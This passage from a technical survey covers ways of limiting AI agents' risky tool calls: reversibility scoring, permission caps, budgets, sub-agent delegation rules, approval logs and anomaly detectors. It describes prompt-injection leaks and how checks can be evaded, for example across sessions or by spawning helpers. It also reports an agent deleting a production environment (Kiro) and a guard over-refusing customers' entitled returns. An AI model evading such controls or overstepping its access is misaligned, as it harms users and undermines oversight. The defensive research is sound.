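Closing a browser tab doesn't belong to a single class, because whether it can be undone depends on the browser and the page. Reopening a tab restored half-written text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. If the page saved a copy after every change, the text came back in every browser. An agent usually can't tell which kind of page it is closing.

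All these tests took place on isolated systems with no outsiders. Trofimov and Novikov describe what can go wrong when others are involved. In one case, an agent sends a supplier an offer and later successfully withdraws it, but the supplier has already acted on the offer, and the withdrawal doesn't undo that action.

Trying to undo an action can also cause damage. Suppose the shop's agent charges a customer's card, gets no confirmation and issues a refund to be safe. If the charge never went through, the shop has paid out money it never received. An agent should therefore confirm that an action happened before trying to reverse it, or use an undo tool that checks this itself.

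### A replay of recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs to see what they would change in practice. The runs came from τ²-Bench and from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the content an agent reads. Of these runs, 949 contained a planted attack, and the attacker's goal was met in 47 of them. They could link 29 of those to a specific action.

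They tested a version of their software called the session guard, which tracks what the agent has already read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises to R4 every call that could send information out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They compared it with a rule that asks for approval of every write and a rule that asks only about severe actions.

| Rule | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | Approvals in 1,209 harmless runs |
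|---|---|---|
| Severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The guard's perfect score comes from one decision, which is to treat opening a web page as a possible data leak. An agent could add a customer's name to the end of a web address, and whoever runs the site would find it in their logs. When Waghmare and Sufi treated these visits as ordinary reading, the guard stopped 18 attack actions, the same number as the rule for writes. Checking for leaks through web addresses looks worthwhile, but a deployer could add this check to a plain read/write rule without using any of the five classes.

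Waghmare and Sufi had also expected the guard to need fewer approvals in harmless runs than the rule for writes, but it needed nine more. It asked for approval 13 more times in workplace-chat tasks and four fewer times in office tasks. The totals were identical in the retail, airline and telecom tasks, which most resemble the shop's support desk.

The guard asks for approval from R2 upwards, so it avoids an approval request only when the agent changes something restorable, which the recorded agents rarely did. Adding automatic backups made 15 of 59 file edits restorable, but only one of those was in a harmless run. A deployer who wants fewer approvals would have to give the agent a budget for compensable actions, which the replay did not test, or rebuild tools so that more of their effects are restorable.

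### Searching for a way back

The question of whether an action can be undone is much older than language models. In STRIPS, a formal language for planning problems from the early 1970s, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions returns the system to its earlier state. Planning researchers later also studied whether one fixed sequence can undo the action from every starting state.

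Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, have developed ways to estimate reversibility. In 2017, Eysenbach and colleagues trained a second policy solely to return a robot to its starting state. This policy cut an attempt short when a successful return looked unlikely. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict which of two observations came first. If the order is obvious, as with an intact and a broken glass, the step between them is probably hard to reverse. Krakovna and colleagues penalized agents for cutting off access to states that would otherwise have remained reachable.

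The idea of compensation comes from database research. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas, long transactions split into steps, each paired with another step that makes up for it. Zhai and colleagues base their classes on sagas. They argue that only better tools, such as a booking service that offers free cancellation, can reduce the cost of compensating for an action already taken, and that a better model can't.

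*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the planners' definition to tool calls. The program it describes looks for an inverse sequence, a series of calls that would reverse the proposed one, and blocks the call if it finds none that is good enough. A person first writes down what can undo each tool's effects and how much would be lost. The program uses these notes and the current contents of the database to score each step of the inverse sequence from 0 to 1.

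An exact inverse scores $w$, the author's confidence in the note. A compensating step with a loss $l$, such as a cancellation fee, scores $w(1-l)$. Anything that uses up a resource for good or reaches an outsider scores 0. The score of a whole sequence $\pi$ is that of its weakest step $u$:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

POLAR blocks a call when the score is below 0.80. Suppose an agent is about to change a passenger's flight, and the passenger could change back by paying a fee. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, the score is 0.855 and the call goes ahead. If the plan also included e-mailing the passenger a travel certificate, that step would score 0, and so would the whole plan.

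Taking the minimum reversibility score across a plan's actions stops a long list of harmless steps from hiding one irreversible step. But like a limit on single payments, it ignores how losses add up. Ten flight changes, each with a fee, score the same as one.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-Bench. Task reward, roughly the share of tasks an agent completes correctly, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain and fell in most of the others. Four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks, and the other four gains were at most 0.053. On retail tasks, the reward of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had often blocked it from processing returns and exchanges, which customers are entitled to ask for.

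The search may have contributed little even to the airline gains. In one variant, POLAR accepted only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, because rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation, so this variant refused nearly every change. It raised one model's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. A weak agent's changes are often wrong, so blocking almost all of them may be enough to improve its score.

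Task reward also does not measure prevented harm. POLAR blocked 1,745 calls across the main tests, and nobody labelled them as harmful or legitimate. POLAR did not test the inverse sequences it found, so it could approve a call based on an undo that fails, like the soft reset after a merge. Running the call and its undo on a copy of the system first would catch some of these failures.

POLAR gives a reason for each refusal, such as a missing inverse or an effect on an outsider, which a deployer can check and correct. Like the Reversibility Classes, it relies on people to record the facts in advance. Whether a model can judge for itself what it can undo is a separate question with its own evidence.

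### How common irreversible actions are

The best available estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If that rate held everywhere, a rule that stopped only irreversible actions would interrupt an agent about once every 125 tool calls.

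Claude, an AI model, made those ratings from the context of each call. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, although they checked the method against internal data where they could. They looked at each call without the rest of its session and could not always tell real use from tests.

The figure also reflects what agents were doing around the start of 2026. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files hundreds of times and can easily undo most of the edits. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. A support agent that makes ten calls per ticket, the last of which sends an emailed reply, would take an irreversible action in one call out of ten.

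## Measuring and capping how far the damage can spread

An e-mail to one customer and an e-mail to every customer both fall into class R4 because they are equally irreversible, though the second can do more damage. The number of changes also matters when actions are restorable. Undoing one wrong edit takes a moment, but undoing 40,000 can close a shop for a day.

Deployers have to distinguish an agent's reach, which is everything its credentials would let it affect, from the blast radius of a call, which is what that one call would affect. In the PocketOS deletion, the access token's reach was everything the company kept on Railway. The call's blast radius was one storage volume, the backups inside it and the rental firms whose bookings it held. A deployer can cap reach in advance without predicting what the agent will do, but an approver has to work out the blast radius of each call when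 the agent proposes it.

### Counting what a call would affect

The rows that a database deletion would remove are often easy to count. A deletion command contains a condition that selects rows, such as all orders from customer 812, and a program can first run a query that counts the matching rows. If the agent left out the condition, the count might be 41,000 instead of 3. The program should count and delete in one transaction that keeps other users from changing the rows in between. It also has to count the rows in other tables that the database's cascade rules would delete, such as a deleted customer's orders and invoices.

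Counting recipients requires similar care. A message to a single address may go to a mailing list of 20,000 people, and any number of people could open a file shared with "anyone who has the link".

Dependent systems are harder to count because a resource often has no record of what relies on it. Encryption keys are an extreme case. Deleting a key can make everything encrypted with it unreadable, yet AWS does not record how much data its customers have encrypted with each key. The AWS deletion screen does show when each key was last used. A recent date is a good reason to stop, but an old date doesn't show that the key is safe to delete. A key last used eleven months ago may protect an archive that the accountant opens once a year. Researchers have also asked models to rank cloud resources by blast radius, though an approver who has an exact count doesn't need an estimate.

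A deployer can measure an agent's reach by listing everything its credentials allow and comparing that list with what the agent has used. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* suggests this comparison for whole companies, using data on when anyone last tried to use each permitted service. A support agent that can edit 60,000 customer records but edits only 30 a day has far more reach than it needs.

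### Capping reach with cloud permissions

Cloud providers had to deal with reach long before AI agents existed, because thousands of employees and programs may hold credentials for the same systems. In AWS, some policies grant permissions and others only cap them. A permissions boundary caps a single user or role, a role being a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a while. A service control policy caps every account in a group of accounts, and a session policy caps one temporary login. Apart from permissions that come from the resource's own policy, a request succeeds only if the grant and all the caps allow it:

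$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_{\text{granted}} \cap P_{\text{boundary}} \cap P_{\text{organisation}} \cap P_{\text{session}}$$

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user whose boundary covers three services, none of which manages users. If someone then grants her permission to create users, her attempt to create one fails. With only those two policies she can't use the three services either, because the boundary itself grants no permissions. A boundary would protect an agent's deployer in the same way if a colleague later gave the agent's role far too many permissions.

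Organisation-wide caps, which AWS calls service control policies, are harder to get around because they bind even an account's root user, who otherwise controls everything in it. One policy that AWS publishes stops every user in a project from closing the account or moving it to another organisation. But the caps don't apply to the management account, from which a company administers the others, so an agent should never run there. Whoever controls the caps can also do lasting damage, because switching the feature off detaches every service control policy in the organisation, and switching it on again does not reattach them.

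A company can also put its test and live systems in separate accounts. A credential for the test account then doesn't work on the live one unless someone has granted it access. This separation fails if the test agent can read a file containing a live credential, which is roughly how PocketOS's agent got its token.

Short-lived credentials reduce this danger because a forgotten token stops working after minutes or hours. A session policy can also limit each credential to the current task. AWS's *Understanding permissions* describes a strict version for outside companies that need temporary access to a customer's account. Nobody can edit the permission boundary once it is approved, so a company that needs more access must register a new one and send the customer a new request. However, a credential can still do harm before it expires, since deleting a database takes only seconds.

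Most gaps in these caps arise where a resource's own policy grants access. For example, if a boundary omits the service that stores passwords, a user can still read a stored password whose policy names that user directly. An explicit denial in the boundary would prevent this, so deployers should explicitly deny whatever an agent must never touch. Service control policies also don't apply to users from outside the organisation. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* describes a matching cap on what anyone may do to the organisation's resources.

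### Locks, old versions and waiting periods

Other protections are set on the resource itself. Many cloud databases have a deletion-protection setting that blocks every request to delete the database until someone turns the setting off. It helps only if the agent's credentials don't allow the agent to turn it off.

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, lets users lock many kinds of resources. According to Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure*, a delete lock on one resource also blocks deletion of the whole group it belongs to, including the unlocked resources. Microsoft explains that the locks cover only the interface for managing resources, not the data inside them. A lock on the shop's database server would stop an agent from deleting the server but not from emptying the orders table.

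Versioned storage lets the deletion happen but keeps the old data. In Amazon's S3 file storage, deleting a file in a versioned folder adds a marker that hides it, and AWS says customers can always restore the previous version. Versioning is off by default, and even when it is on, a request that names a particular version deletes that version permanently, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning*. S3 has a separate permission for such requests, so a deployer can allow the agent ordinary deletions and withhold permanent ones. The agent's deletions are then restorable, but only because it lacks the second permission.

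AWS waits 7 to 30 days before destroying an encryption key, with 30 as the default, and anyone with the right permission can cancel the deletion during that time. Blockchain timelocks also use a delay, but AWS disables the key as soon as the wait begins, so a system that needs it gets an error while the mistake can still be fixed. That error may come late, because a running service can keep using its copy of a data key until it next has to ask AWS to decrypt something. According to AWS, customers can set an alarm for attempts to use the key and restrict which waiting periods a caller may choose. An agent that is allowed to schedule deletions should have to use the full 30 days.

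| Mechanism | Does it limit reach? | Does it make an action reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions boundary | Yes, for one user or role | No |
| Organisation-wide denial | Yes, for all member accounts | No |
| Separate accounts | Yes, to one account's systems | No |
| Short-lived credentials | Yes, mainly in time | No |
| Deletion protection, resource locks | Yes, for deletion and some changes | No |
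| Versioned storage | No | Yes, for overwriting and ordinary deletion |
| Waiting period for encryption keys | No | Yes, until the period ends |

### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused it, but Amazon disputes this.

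The newspaper's account, summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, relies on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro make some changes, and the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon treated the agent as an extension of the engineer using it and gave it the same permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that would normally be required.

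Amazon attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". Its statement says the interruption was brief, without giving a length, and affected only one service in one of 39 regions. Amazon says the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any developer tool or with manual work, and that it received no customer inquiries. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes a further explanation, that Kiro asks for authorization by default but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon employees told the newspaper that another of the company's AI tools had caused a second incident, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

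The dispute is mostly about whom to blame. In both accounts, the agent had more access than its task needed, since a misconfigured role also gives an agent excess access. Amazon now requires peer review for access to production systems, a remedy that fits either account. The separation between regions also seems to have contained the outage, since neither account has it spreading beyond one region. A reversibility label might not have stopped the agent, because deleting an environment to recreate it looks reversible to anyone who overlooks the hours between deletion and recreation.

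Amazon gave a similar explanation for some later incidents. According to Fortune (2026), the company has said publicly that only one of them involved AI, that the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let a user error have "broader impact than it should have". Internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the incidents.

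### A score that combines blast radius and reversibility

Some designs put both criteria into one number. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, describe GuardedAct, a system for repairing online services that consist of many small programs. When one of them fails, a language model proposes repairs from a list of five types, such as restarting a service or going back to its previous configuration. GuardedAct tries each proposal on a simulated copy of the system and estimates its blast radius:

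$$B(a) = \sum_{s} w(s)\, p(s \mid a)$$

The sum covers the services within three steps of the target in the dependency graph. The weight $w(s)$ is a service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1. The term $p(s \mid a)$ is the fraction of a simulated minute during which the service is much slower or fails much more often than before. Suppose restarting the shop's order service would disturb the checkout ($w = 0.8$) for half of that minute and the e-mail service ($w = 0.2$) for all of it. The blast radius is then $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6$.

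GuardedAct combines this with a reversibility score $r$, from 0 for an action nobody can undo to 1 for one that is easy to undo, to get a "rollback confidence":

$$RC(a) = 1 - \frac{B(a)}{B_{\max}}\,(1 - r(a))$$

Here $B_{\max}$ is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed in the current incident. By default, a repair with a score of at least 0.6 runs automatically, and a person reviews the rest.

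Restarts have an $r$ of only 0.10. If the worst proposal on the list has a blast radius of 2.0, the restart's ratio is 0.3 and its score is $1 - 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.73$, so it runs without review. A small blast radius has outweighed near-irreversibility. The formula allows this for every type of repair, up to the ratios in the last column:

| Repair | $r$ | Runs automatically if $B/B_{\max}$ is at most |
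|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Drain a service of its work | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Shift traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Return to the old configuration | 0.90 | Any value |

That trade-off may be right for restarts, which at worst lose some unfinished work, but it is a poor rule for a support agent. Even an action with an $r$ of zero would pass at a ratio of 0.4, and an e-mail that exposes one customer's address has a tiny blast radius compared with almost anything else.

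The dependence on $B_{\max}$ is harder to defend. If the model had not proposed the repair with a blast radius of 2.0, and the restart had been the largest action on the list, the restart's ratio would be 1 and its score 0.10. A person would then have to review it, even though its effects would be the same. So adding one reckless proposal can let a model's other proposals through without review. A fixed maximum for each system would solve this, and a separate minimum for $r$ would keep a small blast radius from cancelling out irreversibility.

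The blast radius measure also omits data loss. It counts slow and failing services, weighted by traffic, so deleting a backup that nothing is using would score zero. None of GuardedAct's five repairs deletes data, but a deployer who used the formula for a general-purpose agent would have to add data loss to it.

In 500 trials with five kinds of fault on a test application, GuardedAct restored the system in 87.4% of cases and degraded 5.2% of the services that had been working. A model that acted directly restored it in 64% of cases and degraded 25.6% of those services. Part of the gain came from the short list of repairs, which reduced degradation to 14.2% even without simulation or scoring. GuardedAct also sent 35% of actions to a person, which none of the other methods did.

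When Cai and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3, the recovery rate rose from 65% to 94% and the harm rate rose from under 2% to 12%. Removing the check cut recovery by 14 to 20 points. If both results are right, most of the check's benefit comes from stopping the few repairs that score below 0.3. Under the formula, only restarts and drains whose blast radius is close to the largest on the list can score that low.

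### Budgets for irreversible actions

Like a limit on single payments, a check on each call misses harm that builds up: an agent that deletes 20 old records an hour removes 3,360 in a week. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an irreversibility budget for military agents that works much like a spending budget. Each tool call $a$ has a score $\iota(a)$ between 0, for something like a database query, and 1, for something nobody can undo. The system adds the scores up:

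$$I_C(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \iota(a_j)$$

When the total reaches the budget, the agent must pause until a person authorizes it to continue. It must also present its planned calls and their projected scores before making them, so that the person can see what the plan would lead to. Agents in a group also share a budget. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones have individual budgets of 5.0, which add up to 40.0, but the group is limited to 25.0.

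As written, the rule lets an agent exceed its budget. An agent that has used 4.9 of its 5.0 can make one more call with a score of 1 and finish at 5.9, because the pause comes after the total reaches the limit. Adding the next call's score to the total before running the call, as payment systems do with money, would prevent this. Refilling the budget is also weaker than the usual kind of approval, because the person authorizes an amount of future irreversibility and can't know exactly which actions will use it up.

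Sahoo's invented drone scenario illustrates the budget but does not test whether it reduces harm. In one simulation, a budget for agents increased harm. The shop would also need different numbers, because a budget of 5.0 would stop the support agent after five customers if every e-mailed reply scored 1.

### Passing authority to sub-agents

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents, and permissions can grow with each handover. Cloud permissions do not rule this out. In AWS's example of delegated administration, an employee named Zhang is allowed to create new users whose permissions stay within a boundary his administrator wrote. Zhang can't open any stored files, but he can create a user who can. AWS points out that the administrator is in effect trusting him with that access. An agent with Zhang's permissions could get around its own limits by creating a helper that has the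 access it lacks.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes rules that make this impossible. A program outside the models computes each sub-agent's permissions as the overlap between its parent's permissions and what its role needs. Prohibitions pass down the chain and only accumulate. Each sub-agent also has a blast-radius budget with a ceiling no higher than its parent's, and whatever the parent has already used counts against it. The resources within the reach of the agent at position $i$ are then

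$$BR_{\max}(p_i) = R(p_i) \cap \{\, r : \text{blast}(r) \le \beta_{\max}(p_i) - \beta_{\text{consumed}}(p_i) \,\}$$

where $R(p_i)$ is the set of resources it has permission to use, $\text{blast}(r)$ is a score from 0 to 1 for resource $r$, and the difference on the right is its remaining budget.

Muruaga proves that this set can never grow from parent to sub-agent. The sub-agent's permitted resources are a subset of its parent's, and its remaining budget is no larger, so any resource that passes both conditions for the sub-agent also passes them for the parent. An attacker who takes over a sub-agent can reach only what that sub-agent could already reach.

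The proof allows a sub-agent as much reach as its parent. Muruaga suggests multiplying the ceiling by 0.7 at each handover so that reach shrinks. His illustrative scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared document, 0.72 for a customer's personal data, 0.78 for sending an external e-mail and 0.88 for a production database. If the first agent has a ceiling of 1.0, its sub-agent has 0.7 and can use only the calendar and the document. Two handovers later, the ceiling is 0.34, which leaves only the calendar. This is safe, but a shop whose sub-agents answer customers would have to start with a higher ceiling.

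The theorem covers only a single chain, so it doesn't limit what several sub-agents do together. If one agent starts five sub-agents and each has its own copy of the remaining budget, together they can use five times that amount. They need one counter between them, as in Sahoo's shared budget for drones.

### Who assigns the scores

Both kinds of budget depend on numbers that someone has to choose. Under Sahoo's proposal, developers build the classification of actions into the agent, the agency buying the system verifies the classification, and the commander sets the size of the budget for each mission. The agency's check matters because an agent that rarely pauses is easier to sell, which gives developers a reason to score actions low. Muruaga leaves the scores to the organisation that deploys the agents. By default, 40% of a resource's score comes from how many people and systems it affects,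 40% from irreversibility and 20% from the sensitivity of its data. Cai and colleagues set GuardedAct's reversibility scores from 30 hand-labelled recovery records.

Muruaga's theorem holds for any scores, including bad ones. If the deployer mistakenly gave the production database a score of 0.1, a sub-agent with permission to use the database could do so with almost no budget left, and the proof would still be valid. About half of the ratings in Waghmare and Sufi's registry changed on review, which suggests that such mistakes would be common.

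Unlike amounts of money, scores that rank resources sensibly may still give meaningless totals. Seven calendar edits at 0.14 add up to 0.98, more than one use of the production database at 0.88, though few companies would prefer the database use. Where a natural unit exists, a deployer can avoid this problem by setting limits in that unit, such as 200 deleted records a day or 50 outside recipients. Such limits require more rules, but anyone can check the count.

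### Harmless steps that combine

Some combinations of actions do harm that adding up their individual scores would not reveal. Suppose an agent tidying up storage proposes to delete a backup. The live database still exists, so the shop can make another copy. Later, the agent proposes to delete the live database, which looks restorable because the records still list the backup. Each deletion is recoverable when judged against the system's initial state, but together they destroy the data. An approver therefore has to judge each call against the state left by the earlier calls.

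Leaks, too, can come from steps an agent is allowed to take. Muruaga's system records the kinds of action taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair, such as reading confidential data and then sending something outside. Longer patterns catch detours, such as reading a file, copying it and sending the copy to a colleague.

Muruaga tested this on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks through planted instructions, assuming that the model obeys the attacker. The rules blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. With one pair missing from the list, 39.9% of them succeeded, so the protection depends on the list being complete. Of the 510 attacks that do direct harm, 60.4% still succeeded, mostly because they needed only one permitted action. With the rules in place, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also completed 8.6 percentage points fewer of its users' tasks on AgentDojo, even with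 simulated human approvals.

This method fits the support agent poorly, because the agent's job is to read customer records and then write to customers. Muruaga lets a deployer lift the ban on a pair when the declared task needs both actions, but this removes the protection against that pair. The shop would instead need a rule restricting the e-mail action's arguments, such as one that allows e-mail only to the customer on the open ticket.

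The history also ends with the session. An agent that reads a confidential file in one session and sends it in the next gets past the check, which Muruaga acknowledges as a limitation. Spending limits that restart with each session have the same weakness. Keeping the history across sessions would remove this weakness, but an agent that read one confidential file in March might then be unable to send an e-mail in June, so the deployer has to decide when an old action stops counting.

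## Asking when an action is new

An approver can also use an agent's history to check whether a proposed action is new. Under this rule, the agent needs approval the first time it pays a recipient, uses a tool or writes to a folder, and can then repeat that action without approval. The rule can cover new combinations of familiar parts, such as using its everyday refund tool with a bank account it has only used to pay a supplier.

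Such a rule doesn't require estimating what an action costs or whether anyone can undo it. But it assumes that someone checked the first case properly and that nothing important has changed since.

### Holds on new payees and prompts on first use

Some banks delay payments to people the customer has never paid. In Australia, Suncorp Bank (2025) introduced a 24-hour hold on higher-risk fast payments and notifies the customer, who then has time to cancel. Its page *What is Payment on Hold?* gives "certain payments to a new payee" as an example of higher risk. According to PayPal's *Why is the payment I sent on hold?*, a payment may be held for 24 hours if the customer is paying someone new or hasn't sent a payment in a while. These holds depend on a person seeing the notice. If the notice goes to an inbox that the agent manages, the agent could confirm its own mistake.

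In an April 2026 discussion paper, the Reserve Bank of India proposed delaying transfers by up to an hour when the recipient is new and the amount is above ₹10,000 (a little over $100). The sender could cancel during the delay, according to Moneylife's *RBI's Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards*. Outlook Business' *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Delay for Transactions Above ₹10,000 to Fight Digital Fraud* reports that the paper also cites longer delays abroad. British banks can delay suspicious payments by up to 72 hours, and Singapore has 12-hour cooling-off periods for high-risk actions. Any rule like this has to define when a recipient stops being new. If one payment of ₹100 is enough, a fraudster can ask for ₹100 first and a large sum later.

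Cryptocurrency exchanges have more reason to wait, because nobody can recall a confirmed payment. The exchange Gemini lets customers outside the EU and the UK impose a seven-day wait on every new withdrawal address. As of 2024, Coinbase had a similar option with a 48-hour wait. On both exchanges, turning the protection off takes as long as the wait itself, so a thief who gets into the account can't disable it immediately. But both accept every address the customer saved before turning it on, and Coinbase lets the customer add more without a wait for the first eight hours after turning it on. A deployer who starts an agent with a list of approved recipients should check that list by hand, because a bad entry will never trigger a prompt.

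Since version 6.0 of Android, Google's phone operating system, apps have had to ask the user for each new kind of sensitive access while running, instead of requesting it all during installation. The user can then see which feature needs the microphone or the calendar. The user's answer covers a group of related permissions, and once access is granted, the app can use it for any purpose.

Android 11 added three refinements that would also suit agents. Users can allow access to the camera, microphone or location "Only this time". The system withdraws sensitive permissions from apps that nobody has used for a few months. And if a user refuses the same permission more than once, the app can no longer show the prompt.

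### Building a log of approved actions

A deployer can build a similar scheme for an agent, starting by defining what counts as the same action. For each tool, they choose which arguments must match those of an earlier approved call. If only the tool's name has to match, approving one e-mail makes every later e-mail familiar, just as if the user had allowed all e-mail. If the message text has to match too, every reply counts as new.

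*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) offers a workable middle course. The software keeps a list of approved values for each tool argument whose values change slowly, such as recipients, bank accounts and file references. It leaves out message texts and web addresses, which differ from call to call. An e-mail that reveals one customer's address to another customer who is an approved recipient would therefore pass, so the deployer needs a separate check on content.

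Each log entry should record the call and its arguments, the approver, the date, and where important values came from, such as a customer record or a web page. The agent must not be able to edit the log. If the log also records refusals, a program can reject a repeated request without asking the same person again.

When the agent proposes a call, a program compares it with the log. It can match recipients and accounts exactly, but it needs a range for numbers, since a €41 refund is hardly new after a €40 one. It should also check whether the values have appeared together before. A call that fails any of these tests goes to an approver, who may well allow it. A match shows only that someone approved a similar call before, which isn't consent to this one.

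Approvals should also expire. Android's limit runs from the last use, so an app that someone opens every week keeps its permissions indefinitely. A deployer can add a fixed end date, such as a year after the approval, so that frequent actions also need to be approved again.

Some approvals should lapse as soon as the facts behind them change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to do this with version numbers. An authorization can carry the version number of the facts and decisions it depends on. If someone withdraws an approval, the version advances, and the program that checks the call just before it takes effect rejects any authorization with the old number. The agent's general permissions stay the same.

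The shop would need this when an e-mail that appears to come from a supplier gives new bank details, a common method of invoice fraud. If the log identifies suppliers only by name, a payment to the new account looks like payment for the usual monthly order. Storing the account number, or cancelling the approval whenever the supplier's record changes, would send the payment to an approver for review.

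### One mailing, two answers

Suppose the coffee-grinder shop has a fixed rule that approves every reply to the customer on an open ticket. After some weeks the log lists 600 customers, and no message in it has gone to more than four people. The agent then proposes to announce a price change in one e-mail to all 600, with every address visible in the "To" field.

| Proposed e-mail | Has the agent e-mailed these customers before? | Has it e-mailed this many at once before? |
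|---|---|---|
| Reply to one of the 600 | Yes | Yes |
| Reply to a first-time customer | No | Yes |
| One message to all 600 | Yes | No |
| One message to 600 strangers | No | No |

A rule based only on whether recipients are new would interrupt the reply to a first-time customer but allow the mass mailing, which would expose 600 addresses. A rule based on the number of recipients would allow the reply and interrupt the mailing. This suits the shop better because the open ticket already shows that the first-time customer expects a reply. As with split payments, the rule has to count recipients over a period such as a day, rather than per message.

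The shop also has to decide how many recipients count as "this many". Suppose a message passes if it has at most twice as many recipients as the largest mailing in the log. If the program then adds each passing message to the log, the limit can rise from 8 to 16 to 32, and the eighth message could go to all 600. The program should therefore leave out of the log any messages that passed only because they resembled earlier ones. The limit then stays at eight recipients until an approver allows a larger mailing.

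### Detecting unusual behaviour

A lookup of past values can't detect familiar steps taken in an unusual order. Anomaly detectors try to learn an agent's normal behaviour from its records and flag departures from it. Microsoft offers one for agents that use its identity service. It builds a baseline of each agent's activity and flags changes such as access to unfamiliar resources or a sudden rise in sign-ins. It detects these only after they happen, but an administrator can set a policy that blocks a flagged agent from further access. Microsoft's documentation gives no error rates.

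In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) learned the usual order of tool calls from normal runs and had a language model summarise the conditions that linked them, such as which symptoms lead to which hospital department. They tested the system on a simulated clinic agent and a simulated purchasing agent. Half of the abnormal runs had an order of calls that did not occur in normal work. The other half had a familiar order but content that made no sense, as when a clinic agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist. On the clinic agent, with the best of five language models, the system caught 141 of 150 abnormal runs with an unfamiliar order and 148 of 150 with a familiar one. In a separate exercise at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 altered sequences, but this figure doesn't measure how often it flagged normal work.

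Sequeira and Iqbal's system first classifies each call by the sequence of earlier calls and the source of each argument. It checks unclear calls against the list of approved values, then uses a language model to compare any that remain unclear with the user's request. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on 4,402 recorded sessions. Detectors given only tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments did little better than guessing, while those also given the text of the arguments and responses did much better.

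In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested simple detectors on synthetic runs from five fields, including banking and e-mail. The table gives the results of all four studies. The false-alarm rate for Liu and colleagues is calculated from their other scores.

| Detector | Abnormal or attacked runs caught | Normal runs flagged |
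|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, clinic agent | 96.3% | About 3% |
| Sequeira and Iqbal, main test | 96.8% | 3.6% |
| Zavrak, graph network | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Zavrak, decision trees | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, logistic regression | 77.1% | 19.2% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, sequence network | 68.2% | 4.5% |

Even the better rates can produce mostly false alerts, because real attacks are probably rare. If attackers hijack a share $\pi$ of sessions, and a detector flags a share $T$ of those and a share $F$ of the others, the share of alerts that are correct is

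$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

If 20 of 1,000 sessions were hijacked, the logistic regression would correctly flag about 15 and falsely flag 188, or roughly 12 false alerts for each correct one. The rates for Liu and colleagues' clinic agent would give about 19 correct alerts and 32 false ones. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets in the 11 published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined. Shares that high make precision look far better than it would be in use.

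There is little evidence on novelty itself. All of these detectors except *TraceAegis* were trained on labelled attacks as well as normal runs, so their scores partly measure resemblance to known attacks. Most of the runs are simulated or come from benchmarks. Only Sequeira and Iqbal's system checks each call before it runs, and they tested it on recordings. The others check finished runs, which is too late to hold a payment. None of the four studies compares a novelty rule with one based on money or reversibility.

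### Harmless novelty and dangerous routine

New tasks can make a detector much too strict. Sequeira and Iqbal fitted their system to one collection of tasks and then tested it on the original tasks of two benchmarks. It allowed only 64.4% of normal runs, compared with 96.4% in the main test. Some runs used new sequences of tools. In others, the user had left the agent to find details such as an account number in a file, which looks much like an attack.

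New tools can also cause false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all tools from their sequence network, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Its training data had included no unknown tools. A version trained with some names hidden flagged only 5% to 7% of normal runs in the same test. A deployer who adds a tool to an agent should expect extra alerts and may have to retrain the detector.

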